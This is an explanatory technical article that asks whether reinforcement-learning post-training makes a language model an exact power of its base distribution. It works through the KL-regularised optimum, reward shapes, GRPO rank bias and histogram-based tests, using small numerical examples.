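# Is a post-trained language model a power of its base distribution? How the claim is tested

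## What does it mean for a trained model to be a power of its base model?

Post-training takes a base model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or solve problems. Many researchers hold that post-training, especially reinforcement learning, mostly "sharpens" the model, making likely outputs likelier and adding little that is new. Read strictly, this means that for every prompt, the trained model's probability for a whole output equals the base model's probability for that output, raised to one fixed exponent and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

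A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

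Such products become extremely small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The sequence log-likelihood of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens, given the prompt. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms; a token with probability one half contributes about −0.69 nats. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that one mathematics model's answers to competition problems average 600 tokens. At an average of −0.2 nats per token, a 600-token answer has a log-likelihood of −120 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 10^52.

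Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

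The base model is the model before the training stage under study, and the tuned model is the same model after it. The base is usually the pretrained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, however, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess and compared each model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RL, so the base is the fine-tuned model.

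### The power distribution

Let x be a prompt, y a complete output, and p(y | x) the base model's probability for that output. The power distribution with exponent α (alpha) is

q(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z(α, x)

where Z(α, x) is the sum of p(y′ | x)^α over every possible output y′ to the prompt. This sum, the normaliser, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each prompt has its own. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, note that nobody can compute it for a real model, because it runs over all possible sequences. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities does not involve Z, however, and most tests of the claim depend on that.

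Suppose that a prompt has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Different exponents then give:

| α | A | B | C | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| towards infinity | 1 | 0 | 0 | towards 0 |

An exponent α of 1 gives back the base model. An exponent below 1 flattens the distribution, making unlikely outputs more probable, and one above 1 sharpens it. As α grows without limit, all the probability goes to the most likely output, the mode, or divides equally among the outputs tied for most likely.

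Output B loses probability at α = 2 even though it is more likely than C. For α above 1, an output gains probability exactly when p^(α−1) is larger than Z. At α = 2, its base probability must therefore be above Z, which is 0.38 here. Z is then the chance that two independent samples from the base model are identical. It is close to 1 for a prompt with one dominant output and close to 0 for an open-ended prompt, so the same exponent can raise the probability of an output on one prompt and lower that of an output with the same base probability on another.

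An exponent that looks mild in the three-output example can change the distribution drastically when the outputs are whole solutions. If one answer has a log-likelihood 10 nats above another, the base model generates it about 22,000 times as often. With α = 4, the gap grows to 40 nats, a ratio of more than 10^17. Even α = 1.1 adds one nat, which multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Gaps of 10 nats or more are common; Talwar and colleagues put the differences between competing blocks of tokens at tens of nats.

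### Where the strict claim came from

The claim grew out of a dispute in 2025 over what RLVR does to a model. Much of the evidence used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Karan and Du cite several papers from that year in which tuned models score higher than base models at small k but lower at large k. This suggests that training may only have moved probability among answers the base model could already produce. Talwar and colleagues also cite He and colleagues (2025), who found that GRPO gives extra probability to sequences that the base model already ranks highly.

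Other researchers still disagree. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) lists studies in which prolonged RL, or grokking (a sudden late jump in learning), extends the range of problems a model can solve. Shen and colleagues cite work in which RL combines pretrained skills into new ones.

Karan and Du introduced the exponent to this dispute in October 2025. They reasoned that if a tuned model is only a sharper version of its base, one should be able to write down the sharper distribution and sample from it without training. They chose the power distribution as "one natural way to sharpen" and reported accuracies near those of GRPO. They proposed it as a target for sampling and did not claim that a GRPO-trained model equals p^α for some α. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, they added that whether sharpening dominates can depend on the setting. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) point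 out in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that Hu and colleagues had already trained a model towards a powered version of its base distribution in 2023.

Later papers shifted from defining a target distribution to describing trained models. Mittal and colleagues state a "distribution sharpening hypothesis", on which post-training mainly makes a model more confident in outputs it already finds plausible. They distinguish two formal versions of this, finding the single most likely output and sampling from p^α. Shen and colleagues wrote the strict claim as a testable equation, in which the RL model's probabilities are proportional to a power of the fine-tuned model's. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives one reason to expect this form, since the power distribution is the exact optimum of an RL objective that rewards the base model's own log-probability.

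The word "sharpening" is still also used more loosely. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it for a change in results, in which success on a single trial rises and the range of problems solvable over repeated trials often shrinks. This definition depends on which answers are correct, so a power of the base need not meet it. If a prompt's most likely output is wrong, a large enough exponent lowers single-trial success.

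### One identity and its predictions

Taking logarithms of the definition gives the identity on which every test rests:

log q(y | x) = α log p(y | x) − log Z(α, x)

For a fixed prompt, log Z is a single number, the same for every output. Four predictions follow for any positive α.

The two models have the same support, meaning the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Taken literally, this is a weak prediction, because a language model normally gives every token some probability. A useful test of support therefore needs a threshold, such as a minimum probability or a number of samples. Top-k and top-p sampling, two common rules that discard unlikely tokens, do create zeros; Talwar and colleagues switched both off to leave the distribution intact.

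Under the strict claim, the two models also rank outputs in the same order, and solutions that are equally likely under the base model stay equally likely after training. This is already a severe condition for a model trained on correctness, because it holds even when one of those solutions is right and the other is wrong.

On a plot of log q against log p, the outputs to one prompt lie on a straight line with slope α and intercept −log Z. In the example above with α = 2, output A has log p = −0.693. Doubling this gives −1.386. Subtracting log Z, which is −0.968, then gives −0.419, the logarithm of 0.658.

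Finally, every pair of outputs gives the same slope. Writing the identity for two outputs and subtracting one line from the other removes Z:

log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x) = α [log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x)]

This equation contains the same information as the straight line but needs only ratios, so a researcher can check it on any small set of outputs that both models can score. Two outputs are not enough, because some positive α always fits if both models rank them in the same order. A third output with a different base probability makes the equation testable, and each additional output makes the test stricter. A tuned model's distribution over a thousand outputs has 999 free numbers, but if the claim is true, α is the only free number once the base model is given.

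So far, α could differ between prompts, but the strict claim requires one exponent for all of them. A model could fail this requirement and still be an exact power on each prompt, for instance if training sharpened its answers to easy questions more than its answers to hard ones. To distinguish the two cases, Shen and colleagues fit one slope to all board positions together and then a separate slope to each. They first centre the log-probabilities by subtracting the average over all legal moves in a position from each move's value. This removes log Z, so every line passes through the origin. Without a step like this, pooled data can mislead because each prompt has its own intercept, and differences between intercepts can look like a slope or hide one.

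### Three claims under one name

"RL sharpens the base model" can mean that the tuned model's outputs are, on average, more likely under the base model than the base model's own samples are. It can also mean that the tuned probability rises with the base probability (a monotone relation), or that the tuned distribution is an exact power of the base distribution. These three claims are not equivalent, even with only three outputs. The table below again uses base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and shows three possible results of training. Its last columns give the average base log-likelihood of the tuned model's outputs and the slopes for the pairs A–B and B–C.

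| Tuned model | A | B | C | Average base log-likelihood | Slope A–B | Slope B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as base | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Likelier on average only | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 5.7 |
| Monotone, not a power | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.90 | 2.9 | 0.33 |
| Power, α = 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | −0.91 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, the average has gone up even though B has overtaken A, so the average doesn't show the change of order. The monotone model and the exact power have almost the same average, and only the slopes distinguish them.

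An exact power with α above 1 satisfies both weaker claims. It keeps the order, and it raises the average base log-likelihood because that average increases with α at a rate equal to the variance of log p under the powered distribution, which is never negative. Neither claim implies that a model is such a power. A monotone relation does not even guarantee sharpening, since a power with α = 0.5 keeps the order but flattens the distribution. Evidence that tuned outputs score highly under the base model therefore supports the weakest of these claims and does not determine the exponent.

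### Lower temperature is a different operation

The power distribution is easy to confuse with the effect of a language model's temperature setting. A temperature τ raises each next-token distribution to the power α = 1/τ and renormalises it, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the next-token probabilities before renormalising. Karan and Du call it a "common misconception" that doing this at every step amounts to sampling from p^α, which applies the exponent to the probability of the whole sequence. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Mittal and colleagues use "tempered sampling" for the whole-sequence power.

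A small example, adapted from Karan and Du, shows the difference. (The probabilities in their October 2025 version sum to 0.90; these sum to 1.) A model writes outputs of two tokens, each either a or b. It gives ab a probability of 0.45, ba and bb 0.275 each, and aa zero. The first token is therefore a with probability 0.45 and b with probability 0.55. In this example, α is 2.

The power distribution squares the probability of each whole output, which gives 0.2025 for ab and about 0.0756 for each of the others. These squares sum to 0.354. Dividing by that sum gives ab a probability of about 0.57, which is also the probability that the first token is a.

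Token-level temperature squares the first-token probabilities instead, giving 0.2025 for a and 0.3025 for b, which normalize to 0.40 and 0.60. Squaring doesn't change the second-token probabilities, because the second token is certain after a, and the two choices after b are equally likely. The output ab therefore has probability 0.40, and ba and bb have 0.30 each.

| Output | Base | Power, α = 2 | Token temperature, α = 2 |
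|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.450 | 0.572 | 0.401 |
| ba | 0.275 | 0.214 | 0.300 |
| bb | 0.275 | 0.214 | 0.300 |

Between ab and ba, the power has a slope of 2, as it must, while token-level temperature has a slope of about 0.59. The temperature setting that should have sharpened the model has made its distribution over whole outputs flatter than the base's.

This happens because token-level temperature normalises locally, dividing at each step by the sum of the powered next-token probabilities, which depends on the tokens already written. The log-probability of a whole output is therefore α log p minus the total of the logs of these sums. That total differs between outputs, whereas a true power subtracts the same log Z from all of them. The sums are smaller at steps where the model is uncertain, and dividing by a smaller sum raises the probability of outputs that pass through those steps relative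 to other outputs. Here ba and bb pass through an even choice with a sum of 0.5, while ab passes through a step whose outcome is certain, with a sum of 1.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact correction. Sampling from the power distribution one token at a time requires multiplying each candidate token's powered probability by a lookahead factor, which is the sum of the powered probabilities of all continuations of that token. Some papers call this factor the twist. In the example, it is 1 for a, which has a single certain continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. The weights become 0.2025 for a and 0.151 for b, and dividing by their sum gives 0.57 for a again. The two methods agree at the last token because no continuation remains. At earlier tokens, they agree only if every candidate has the same lookahead factor.

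The gap can be much larger than in this example. Karan and Du compare a token that leads to one certain continuation with another that leads to N equally likely ones. The power distribution gives more weight to the first token, even when it is less probable, as long as its probability exceeds the second token's divided by N^(1−1/α). With α = 4 and N = 1,000, that divisor is about 178. Token-level temperature, by contrast, always gives more weight to the more probable token.

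Token-level temperature can also change which whole outputs are most likely. Ji and colleagues imagine a model that answers a sum either by planning, with probability 0.4, or by guessing, with probability 0.6. Planning almost always leads to the right answer, so a planned correct answer is the most likely complete output, at 0.38, followed by a correct guess at 0.33 and a wrong guess at 0.27. With α = 4, the power distribution raises the probability of the planned correct answer to about 0.55. Token-level temperature instead cuts the probability of planning to 0.165 at the first step, which makes the planned correct answer the least likely of the three. A tuned model that behaved exactly like its base at a lower temperature would therefore fail the strict claim, and could fail the ranking prediction too.

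The same arithmetic applies when researchers group outputs by their final answer. If the first token in the two-token example is the answer and the second is the way of reaching it, the base model gives answer b more total probability than answer a, 0.55 against 0.45. The power distribution instead favors a, with 0.57, because all of a's probability is in one output and b's is split between two. An exact power keeps the order of complete outputs but can reverse the order of answers, so a test of the strict claim has to score complete outputs.

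## Why might training produce a power of the base, and what else might it produce?

Whether training should turn a base model into a power of itself depends on what the training rewards. Many methods combine a reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The optimal result of such training has an exact formula, which gives a power of the base distribution for one kind of reward and other distributions for the rest.

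### The optimum of KL-regularised RL

For a prompt x, the training objective is

J(q) = E_q[r(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward r of outputs sampled from the tuned model q. The second is a penalty containing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log q(y | x) − log p(y | x) over the same samples. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how much reward is needed to offset a departure from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best model generates only the highest-reward output or outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

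Both terms are averages over samples from q, so they combine into one:

J(q) = −β E_q[log q(y | x) − log p(y | x) − r(x, y)/β]

Now define a new distribution, the reward tilt of the base model:

q*(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_r(x)

With Z_r(x) as the normaliser, log p + r/β equals log q* + log Z_r. Substituting that into the objective gives

J(q) = β log Z_r(x) − β KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation line by line. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

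In the earlier example, the outputs A, B and C have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only B is correct and earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 0.5, the tilt multiplies B's probability by e², about 7.4. After renormalising, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. A is still 2.5 times as likely as C because they have the same reward.

### Rewards that produce a power

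In logarithms, the optimum is log q* = log p + r/β − log Z_r. If the reward is c times the base log-likelihood, the first two terms merge:

log q*(y | x) = (1 + c/β) log p(y | x) − log Z_r(x)

This is a power distribution with exponent α = 1 + c/β. For example, α is 4 when c = 1 and β = 1/3.

Conversely, the optimum is a power with exponent α only if the reward equals β(α − 1) log p plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The reward can therefore depend on the output only through its base likelihood, and it must be linear in log p. A reward that rises nonlinearly with log p would preserve the ranking of outputs, but the trained model's log-probabilities would no longer be linear in log p. A single exponent for all prompts also requires c/β to be the same for every prompt.

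A negative c flattens the distribution, and c = −β gives an exponent of zero, which makes all outputs equally likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this to preserve diversity. Its algorithm adds −β log p to the reward of every output above a quality threshold, so that all these outputs have the same probability at the optimum.

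In the purest case of a likelihood reward, a model learns from its own log-likelihood. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as tilting a model towards outputs with a higher "self-reward", a score computed from the base model alone. Their main example is r = log p. For this reward c is 1, so the optimum is a power of the base with exponent 1 + 1/β, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* states explicitly. As β approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and the optimum concentrates on the most likely output. Huang and colleagues chose this reward because likelihood can indicate quality. When they sampled answers to mathematics problems from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, correct answers had noticeably higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones.

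The result depends on the training method as well as the reward. Huang and colleagues also study a procedure that samples N answers from the base model, keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood, and fine-tunes the model on the kept answers. In the three-output example with N = 2, a model that copied this procedure perfectly would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04. These keep the base model's order, but the slope is 2.5 between A and B and 4.1 between B and C. A power of the base would have the same slope between both pairs, so this method produces only a monotone relation, even though the same self-reward produces a power under the other method.

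Other methods reward the tuned model for its own current confidence. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, analyse a variant of a metric known as self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and averages this over the output. Its expected value is a constant minus H(q)/L, where L is the output length and H(q) is the entropy, the average of −log q. Maximising this reward with a KL penalty therefore means minimising H(q) + Lβ KL(q ‖ p). The solution is a power with exponent

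α = Lβ / (Lβ − 1)

provided that Lβ is greater than 1. If Lβ is 5, the exponent is 1.25, and if Lβ is 1.1, the exponent is 11. At 1 or below, the penalty is too weak to balance the reward, and the optimum puts all probability on the base model's most likely output. The derivation assumes that every output has the same length. With varying lengths, the per-token average weights outputs differently, and the exact power disappears. The original self-certainty metric also takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so its average does not reduce to the entropy in this way.

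### Human raters who prefer typical text

Likelihood can also enter a reward unintentionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between outputs and then train the language model against it. If people tend to prefer familiar wording, the reward model will learn that preference too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as

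r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + c log p(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the output's real usefulness and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. They link the tendency to psychological findings that people like text more, and believe it more readily, when it is easy to process.

To estimate c, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, so that r_true should roughly cancel. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer receives the higher helpfulness rating equal the difference between the two rewards. If r_true cancels, that difference is c times the gap in log-likelihood. They estimated c at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. A gap of one standard deviation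 in likelihood multiplied the odds of the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimate fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer had the higher likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence about people, because the answers may also differ in correctness and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets.

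Putting the modelled reward into the formula for the optimum gives

q*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + c/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The resulting distribution is a power of the base multiplied by a factor that favours useful outputs. It reduces to a pure power only among outputs that are equally useful. Zhang and colleagues argue that such ties are common in creative writing, where many jokes or stories are equally good and typicality determines which are favoured.

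The size of the exponent is much less certain than whether it is above 1, partly because the formula doesn't fix β. With c = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted c to log-likelihoods averaged per token, whereas the formula uses the sum over the whole output. If raters respond to the average, the weight on the sum is c divided by the number of tokens. For 200-token answers, the exponent would then be 1.03 with β = 0.1, or 3.85 with β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. The weight would also vary with answer length, so the result would not be an exact power.

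The regression also cannot separate a preference for typical text from a preference for something correlated with it. Two equally correct answers may differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. A reward for clarity would then look like a reward for likelihood in these data, but it would produce a different tuned model wherever the clearer answer is not the more probable one.

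### Rival explanations and their shapes

Each type of training produces a characteristic pattern in a plot of log q against log p for many outputs to one prompt. The formulas below omit each prompt's normalising constant.

| What training aims at | log q at the optimum | Shape on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| High base likelihood | (1 + c/β) log p | One line with slope 1 + c/β |
| Usefulness and typicality | (1 + c/β) log p + r_true/β | Parallel lines with slope 1 + c/β, one for each level of usefulness |
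| Correctness (reward 1 or 0) | log p + 1/β if correct, log p if wrong | Two parallel lines with slope 1, separated by 1/β |
| Correct answers only | log p if correct, minus infinity if wrong | One line with slope 1, and wrong answers absent |
| A style or length f(y) | log p + f(y)/β | Parallel lines with slope 1, one for each value of f |
| Matching outside examples | Log-probability under the examples' distribution | No fixed relation |

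A correctness reward is the closest match to RLVR, and its optimum does not sharpen the distribution among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the base model, whatever the value of β. Lowering β, which weakens the KL penalty, moves the lines for correct and incorrect answers further apart but leaves their slopes at 1. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 adds 100 nats to the difference in log-probability between two outputs.

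The gap between the lines can reverse the base model's ranking. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one output has a log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, and another has a log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1.0. The second output becomes more likely than the first when β is below about 0.13, the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability. An exact power with a positive exponent always preserves the base model's ranking. However, on a sample that mixes correct and incorrect answers, the two lines can look like a single steeper line.

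As β approaches zero, this optimum becomes the base distribution conditioned on correctness. Sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer gives the same distribution without training. If the base model is correct a quarter of the time, each correct answer becomes four times as likely, which raises its log-probability by 1.39 nats. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on its own high-reward outputs approximates a target of this kind.

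Rewards for style behave like rewards for correctness, with one line on the plot for each level of the style. Zhang and colleagues mention length and style as known biases of reward models. Length is a special case because it is closely tied to likelihood. If each token lowers an answer's log-probability by about 0.2 nats, longer answers lie further to the left on the plot. If the reward divided by β also falls by 0.02 per token, answers of equal length still follow a line with a slope of 1, but all the points together have a slope of about 1.1. A mild preference for short answers can therefore resemble a power with an exponent slightly above 1.

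Supervised fine-tuning on outside data has a different kind of target. Korbak and colleagues describe it as minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the training data to the model. The base model is the starting point but does not appear in the objective, so any relation between log q and log p depends on how closely the examples resemble what the base model already generates. If the examples are samples from a power of the base, the target is that power, and some researchers have trained models this way.

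The shape also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. If the penalty is reversed, so that it averages over the base model's samples, the optimum becomes βp / (Λ − r), where Λ is larger than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 again give two parallel lines with slope 1, but with a different gap. A reward of c log p gives a curve instead of the straight line that a power would give. The reversed penalty matters in practice because GRPO may have estimated it by accident, as GX-Chen and colleagues note.

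### Rank bias in GRPO

In these formulas, a correctness reward leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged, but GRPO seems to change them. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied GRPO on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, had already been through supervised fine-tuning. GRPO training used 9,600 theorems, with 32 proofs sampled for each.

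For the first 800 theorems, He and colleagues computed the probability of every sampled proof before and after training. The ratios of these probabilities varied wildly, so they used a simpler measure. They ranked the 32 proofs of each theorem by initial probability and calculated, for each rank, the share of correct proofs that had become more likely. The share was high for proofs the base model already favoured and close to zero for the rarest ones. They call this pattern rank bias.

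Finite sampling favors answers that are already likely. A correct answer with probability 0.1 appears at least once in 32 samples 97% of the time, while one with probability 0.001 appears only 3% of the time. Training cannot directly reinforce an answer that does not appear, and raising the probability of other answers lowers its probability. But the proofs in He and colleagues' measurement had all appeared in the samples, so a failure to sample them cannot explain the result.

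GRPO's scoring rule does not explain the bias either. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so two correct proofs in the same group receive the same score. He et al. add that multiplying a rare proof's probability by a given factor requires a smaller absolute increase than doing the same for a common proof, which should favour reinforcing rare proofs. They conclude that the bias probably comes from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters.

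As a simplification, suppose a model stores one adjustable number for each output and converts these numbers into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. A gradient step on the average reward changes each number in proportion to the output's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. Of two correct answers, the likelier one therefore gets the larger increase, so the ratio of their probabilities grows even though their rewards are equal. This effect occurs during training and does not appear in the formula for the optimum.

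Rank bias is consistent with a power relation among correct answers, with an exponent above 1. But He and colleagues measured only whether a probability rose, not by how much, so their results don't give a slope, and many patterns other than a power would produce the same trend.

The bias also depends on the training recipe. He et al. reduced the reward for correct proofs that were already likely, by up to a quarter, and took two optimisation passes over each batch of samples. This reversed the bias, so that rare correct proofs gained probability more often than common ones. Extra passes alone made rare proofs gain probability more often but did not remove the bias. GRPO stops reinforcing an output once its probability has grown by a set factor within a batch, so later passes mainly affect proofs that have not reached that limit. Raising the KL penalty from 0.02 to 0.1 did not correct the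 bias. *CoRPO* (2025) cites related work in which reinforcing only correct answers reduced diversity, while penalising only incorrect ones improved pass@k at every k.

### How real training differs from the optimum

All the shapes in the table assume that training reaches the optimum, but actual runs can stop far short of it. He et al. trained on each theorem only once. In their simplified account of early training, each correct sample becomes about 20% more likely, a gain of 0.18 nats. With their default β of 0.02, the optimum for a reward of 1 or 0 would separate correct from incorrect proofs by 50 nats, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would widen that gap. A model partway through training can have a much smaller gap between the two lines, and their slopes can depend more on the optimiser than on the objective.

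The derivation also treats each prompt separately and lets q be any distribution. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt and output, and Korbak and colleagues note that it may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. An update that raises the probability of one proof also changes the probabilities of similar proofs, including ones the model has never sampled, and of answers to other prompts. In the run by He and colleagues, the model attempted each theorem only once, before training on it, yet it solved 7,860 of the 9,600 theorems as training progressed, compared with 7,707 for the unchanged base model. The additional solutions must have come largely from training on other theorems, and a formula that treats each prompt separately does not describe this transfer.

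## How likely are the trained model's outputs under the base model?

Real training runs can stop far from the optimum, so researchers have to measure what a tuned model generates. In the most common test, they sample outputs from both models on the same prompts. They then compute each output's log-likelihood under the base model, which takes a single pass over the prompt and output. If the tuned model's outputs score higher than the base model's, training has moved probability towards outputs that the base model already favoured.

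The test uses only the tuned model's outputs, not its probabilities. So it works even for a model that a company offers only through a paid service, as long as the base model is open.

### Two published comparisons

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on two randomly chosen problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the tuned model was a version of it trained using GRPO with a reward only for correctness. They sampled 16 answers per problem from each model, plus eight per problem from OpenAI's o1 for comparison.

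Yue and colleagues scored the answers by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. An average log-probability of −0.2 nats per token gives a perplexity of 1.22, and lower perplexity means the text is more likely. The perplexities of the tuned model's answers closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already have produced the tuned model's answers, and they also support this view with pass@k results. The perplexity evidence consists of 32 answers per model.

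Karan and Du made a larger comparison on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They used the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to compute the likelihood of its own answers, those of a GRPO-trained version, and those from their sampler, which aims at the power distribution with α = 4. The sampler's answers were more likely than the base model's, but their likelihoods still varied noticeably, while the GRPO answers clustered near the highest likelihoods. Karan and Du also measured the base model's confidence, meaning how concentrated its next-token distributions were along each answer. Confidence was similarly high for the sampler's answers and the GRPO answers.

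The plotted scores do not establish that GRPO acts like an exponent above 4, because they are not the scores that the power distribution uses and the sampler's answers do not follow that distribution.

### What a power predicts for one prompt

For a single prompt, the strict claim predicts how the whole histogram of base log-likelihoods should change, and not only its average. Let ℓ be an output's base log-likelihood and n(ℓ) the number of possible outputs with that value. Each of them has base probability e^ℓ, so the base model's histogram is

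h_p(ℓ) = n(ℓ) e^ℓ

If the tuned model is a power of the base, each of these outputs has probability e^(αℓ)/Z instead, and the tuned histogram is

h_q(ℓ) = n(ℓ) e^(αℓ) / Z

Nobody can count n(ℓ) for a real model, but it cancels when one histogram is divided by the other:

log [h_q(ℓ) / h_p(ℓ)] = (α − 1) ℓ − log Z

The tuned histogram is therefore the base histogram multiplied by exp((α − 1)ℓ) and rescaled, so the log-ratio of the two is a straight line in ℓ with slope α − 1. In the earlier example with α = 2, the probability of output A rises from 0.5 to 0.658 and that of B falls from 0.3 to 0.237. The log-ratios are 0.274 and −0.236. They differ by 0.51, which is also the difference between A and B in base log-likelihood, so the slope is 1.

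Physicists have long used the same relation to check molecular simulations. *Simple quantitative tests to validate sampling from thermodynamic ensembles* (Shirts, 2012) compares the energies that a simulation produces at two temperatures. If the simulation is correct, the log-ratio of the two energy histograms is a straight line whose slope depends only on the temperatures. Energy corresponds to negative log-likelihood here, and the number of molecular states at each energy, which cannot be counted, cancels just as n(ℓ) does.

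Shirts's practical advice also applies to language models. He divides the range that both histograms cover into perhaps 20 to 40 bins, estimates the sampling error in each, and fits a line that gives less weight to the noisy bins. A second method, which needs no bins, fits a logistic regression that predicts which simulation a sample came from using only its energy. For language models, the coefficient on ℓ in such a regression estimates α − 1. Shirts treats a slope as a sign of a fault if it is repeatedly more than two or three standard errors from the expected value. This check works in physics because the expected slope is known in advance. Researchers studying a tuned model don't know α, so they have to check instead whether the line is straight and whether different prompts give the same slope.

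The two histograms must also overlap, which limits the exponents the test can measure. Suppose the base model's log-likelihoods on a prompt roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of −120 nats and a standard deviation of 10. Multiplying a bell curve by exp((α − 1)ℓ) moves its mean up by (α − 1) times the variance and leaves its width unchanged. With α = 1.1, the mean rises by 10 nats, or one standard deviation, and the histograms overlap well. With α = 1.5, it rises by five standard deviations, and a few hundred samples from each model would hardly overlap at all. With α = 4, the formula gives a mean of +180, which is impossible because no log-likelihood can exceed zero. The bell curve is no longer a usable approximation there, but such a power would clearly generate outputs that the base model almost never samples.

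Yue and colleagues found that the tuned model's answers fell within the range of 16 base samples for each problem. If the same were true of total log-likelihoods, and these had a spread of about 10 nats, a tuned model that was a power of its base would have an exponent only a few tenths above 1.

A model trained only on correctness can also produce a rising line. If training simply removes wrong answers, the log-ratio at each likelihood is the log of the share of base outputs there that are correct, minus the log of the overall accuracy. If this share is 20% at −130 nats, 40% at −120 and 80% at −110, the log-ratio rises by 0.69 for every 10 nats, as it would for a power with α = 1.07. But the relative probability of any two correct answers has not changed. The line must flatten at higher likelihoods because the share cannot exceed 100%, but detecting this requires many samples from the most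 likely outputs.

### Outputs with the same likelihood

Even a perfectly straight line does not prove that the tuned model is a power of the base model. Shirts calls his test necessary but not sufficient because it doesn't show whether states with the same energy are equally common. Similarly, a language model's histogram shows the total probability of outputs with a given likelihood under the base model, but not how that probability is divided among them.

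The table below splits each of the outputs A, B and C into a correct and a wrong version with equal base probabilities.

| Output | Base | Power, α = 2 | Another tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.250 | 0.329 | 0.625 |
| A, wrong | 0.250 | 0.329 | 0.033 |
| B, correct | 0.150 | 0.118 | 0.225 |
| B, wrong | 0.150 | 0.118 | 0.012 |
| C, correct | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| C, wrong | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.005 |

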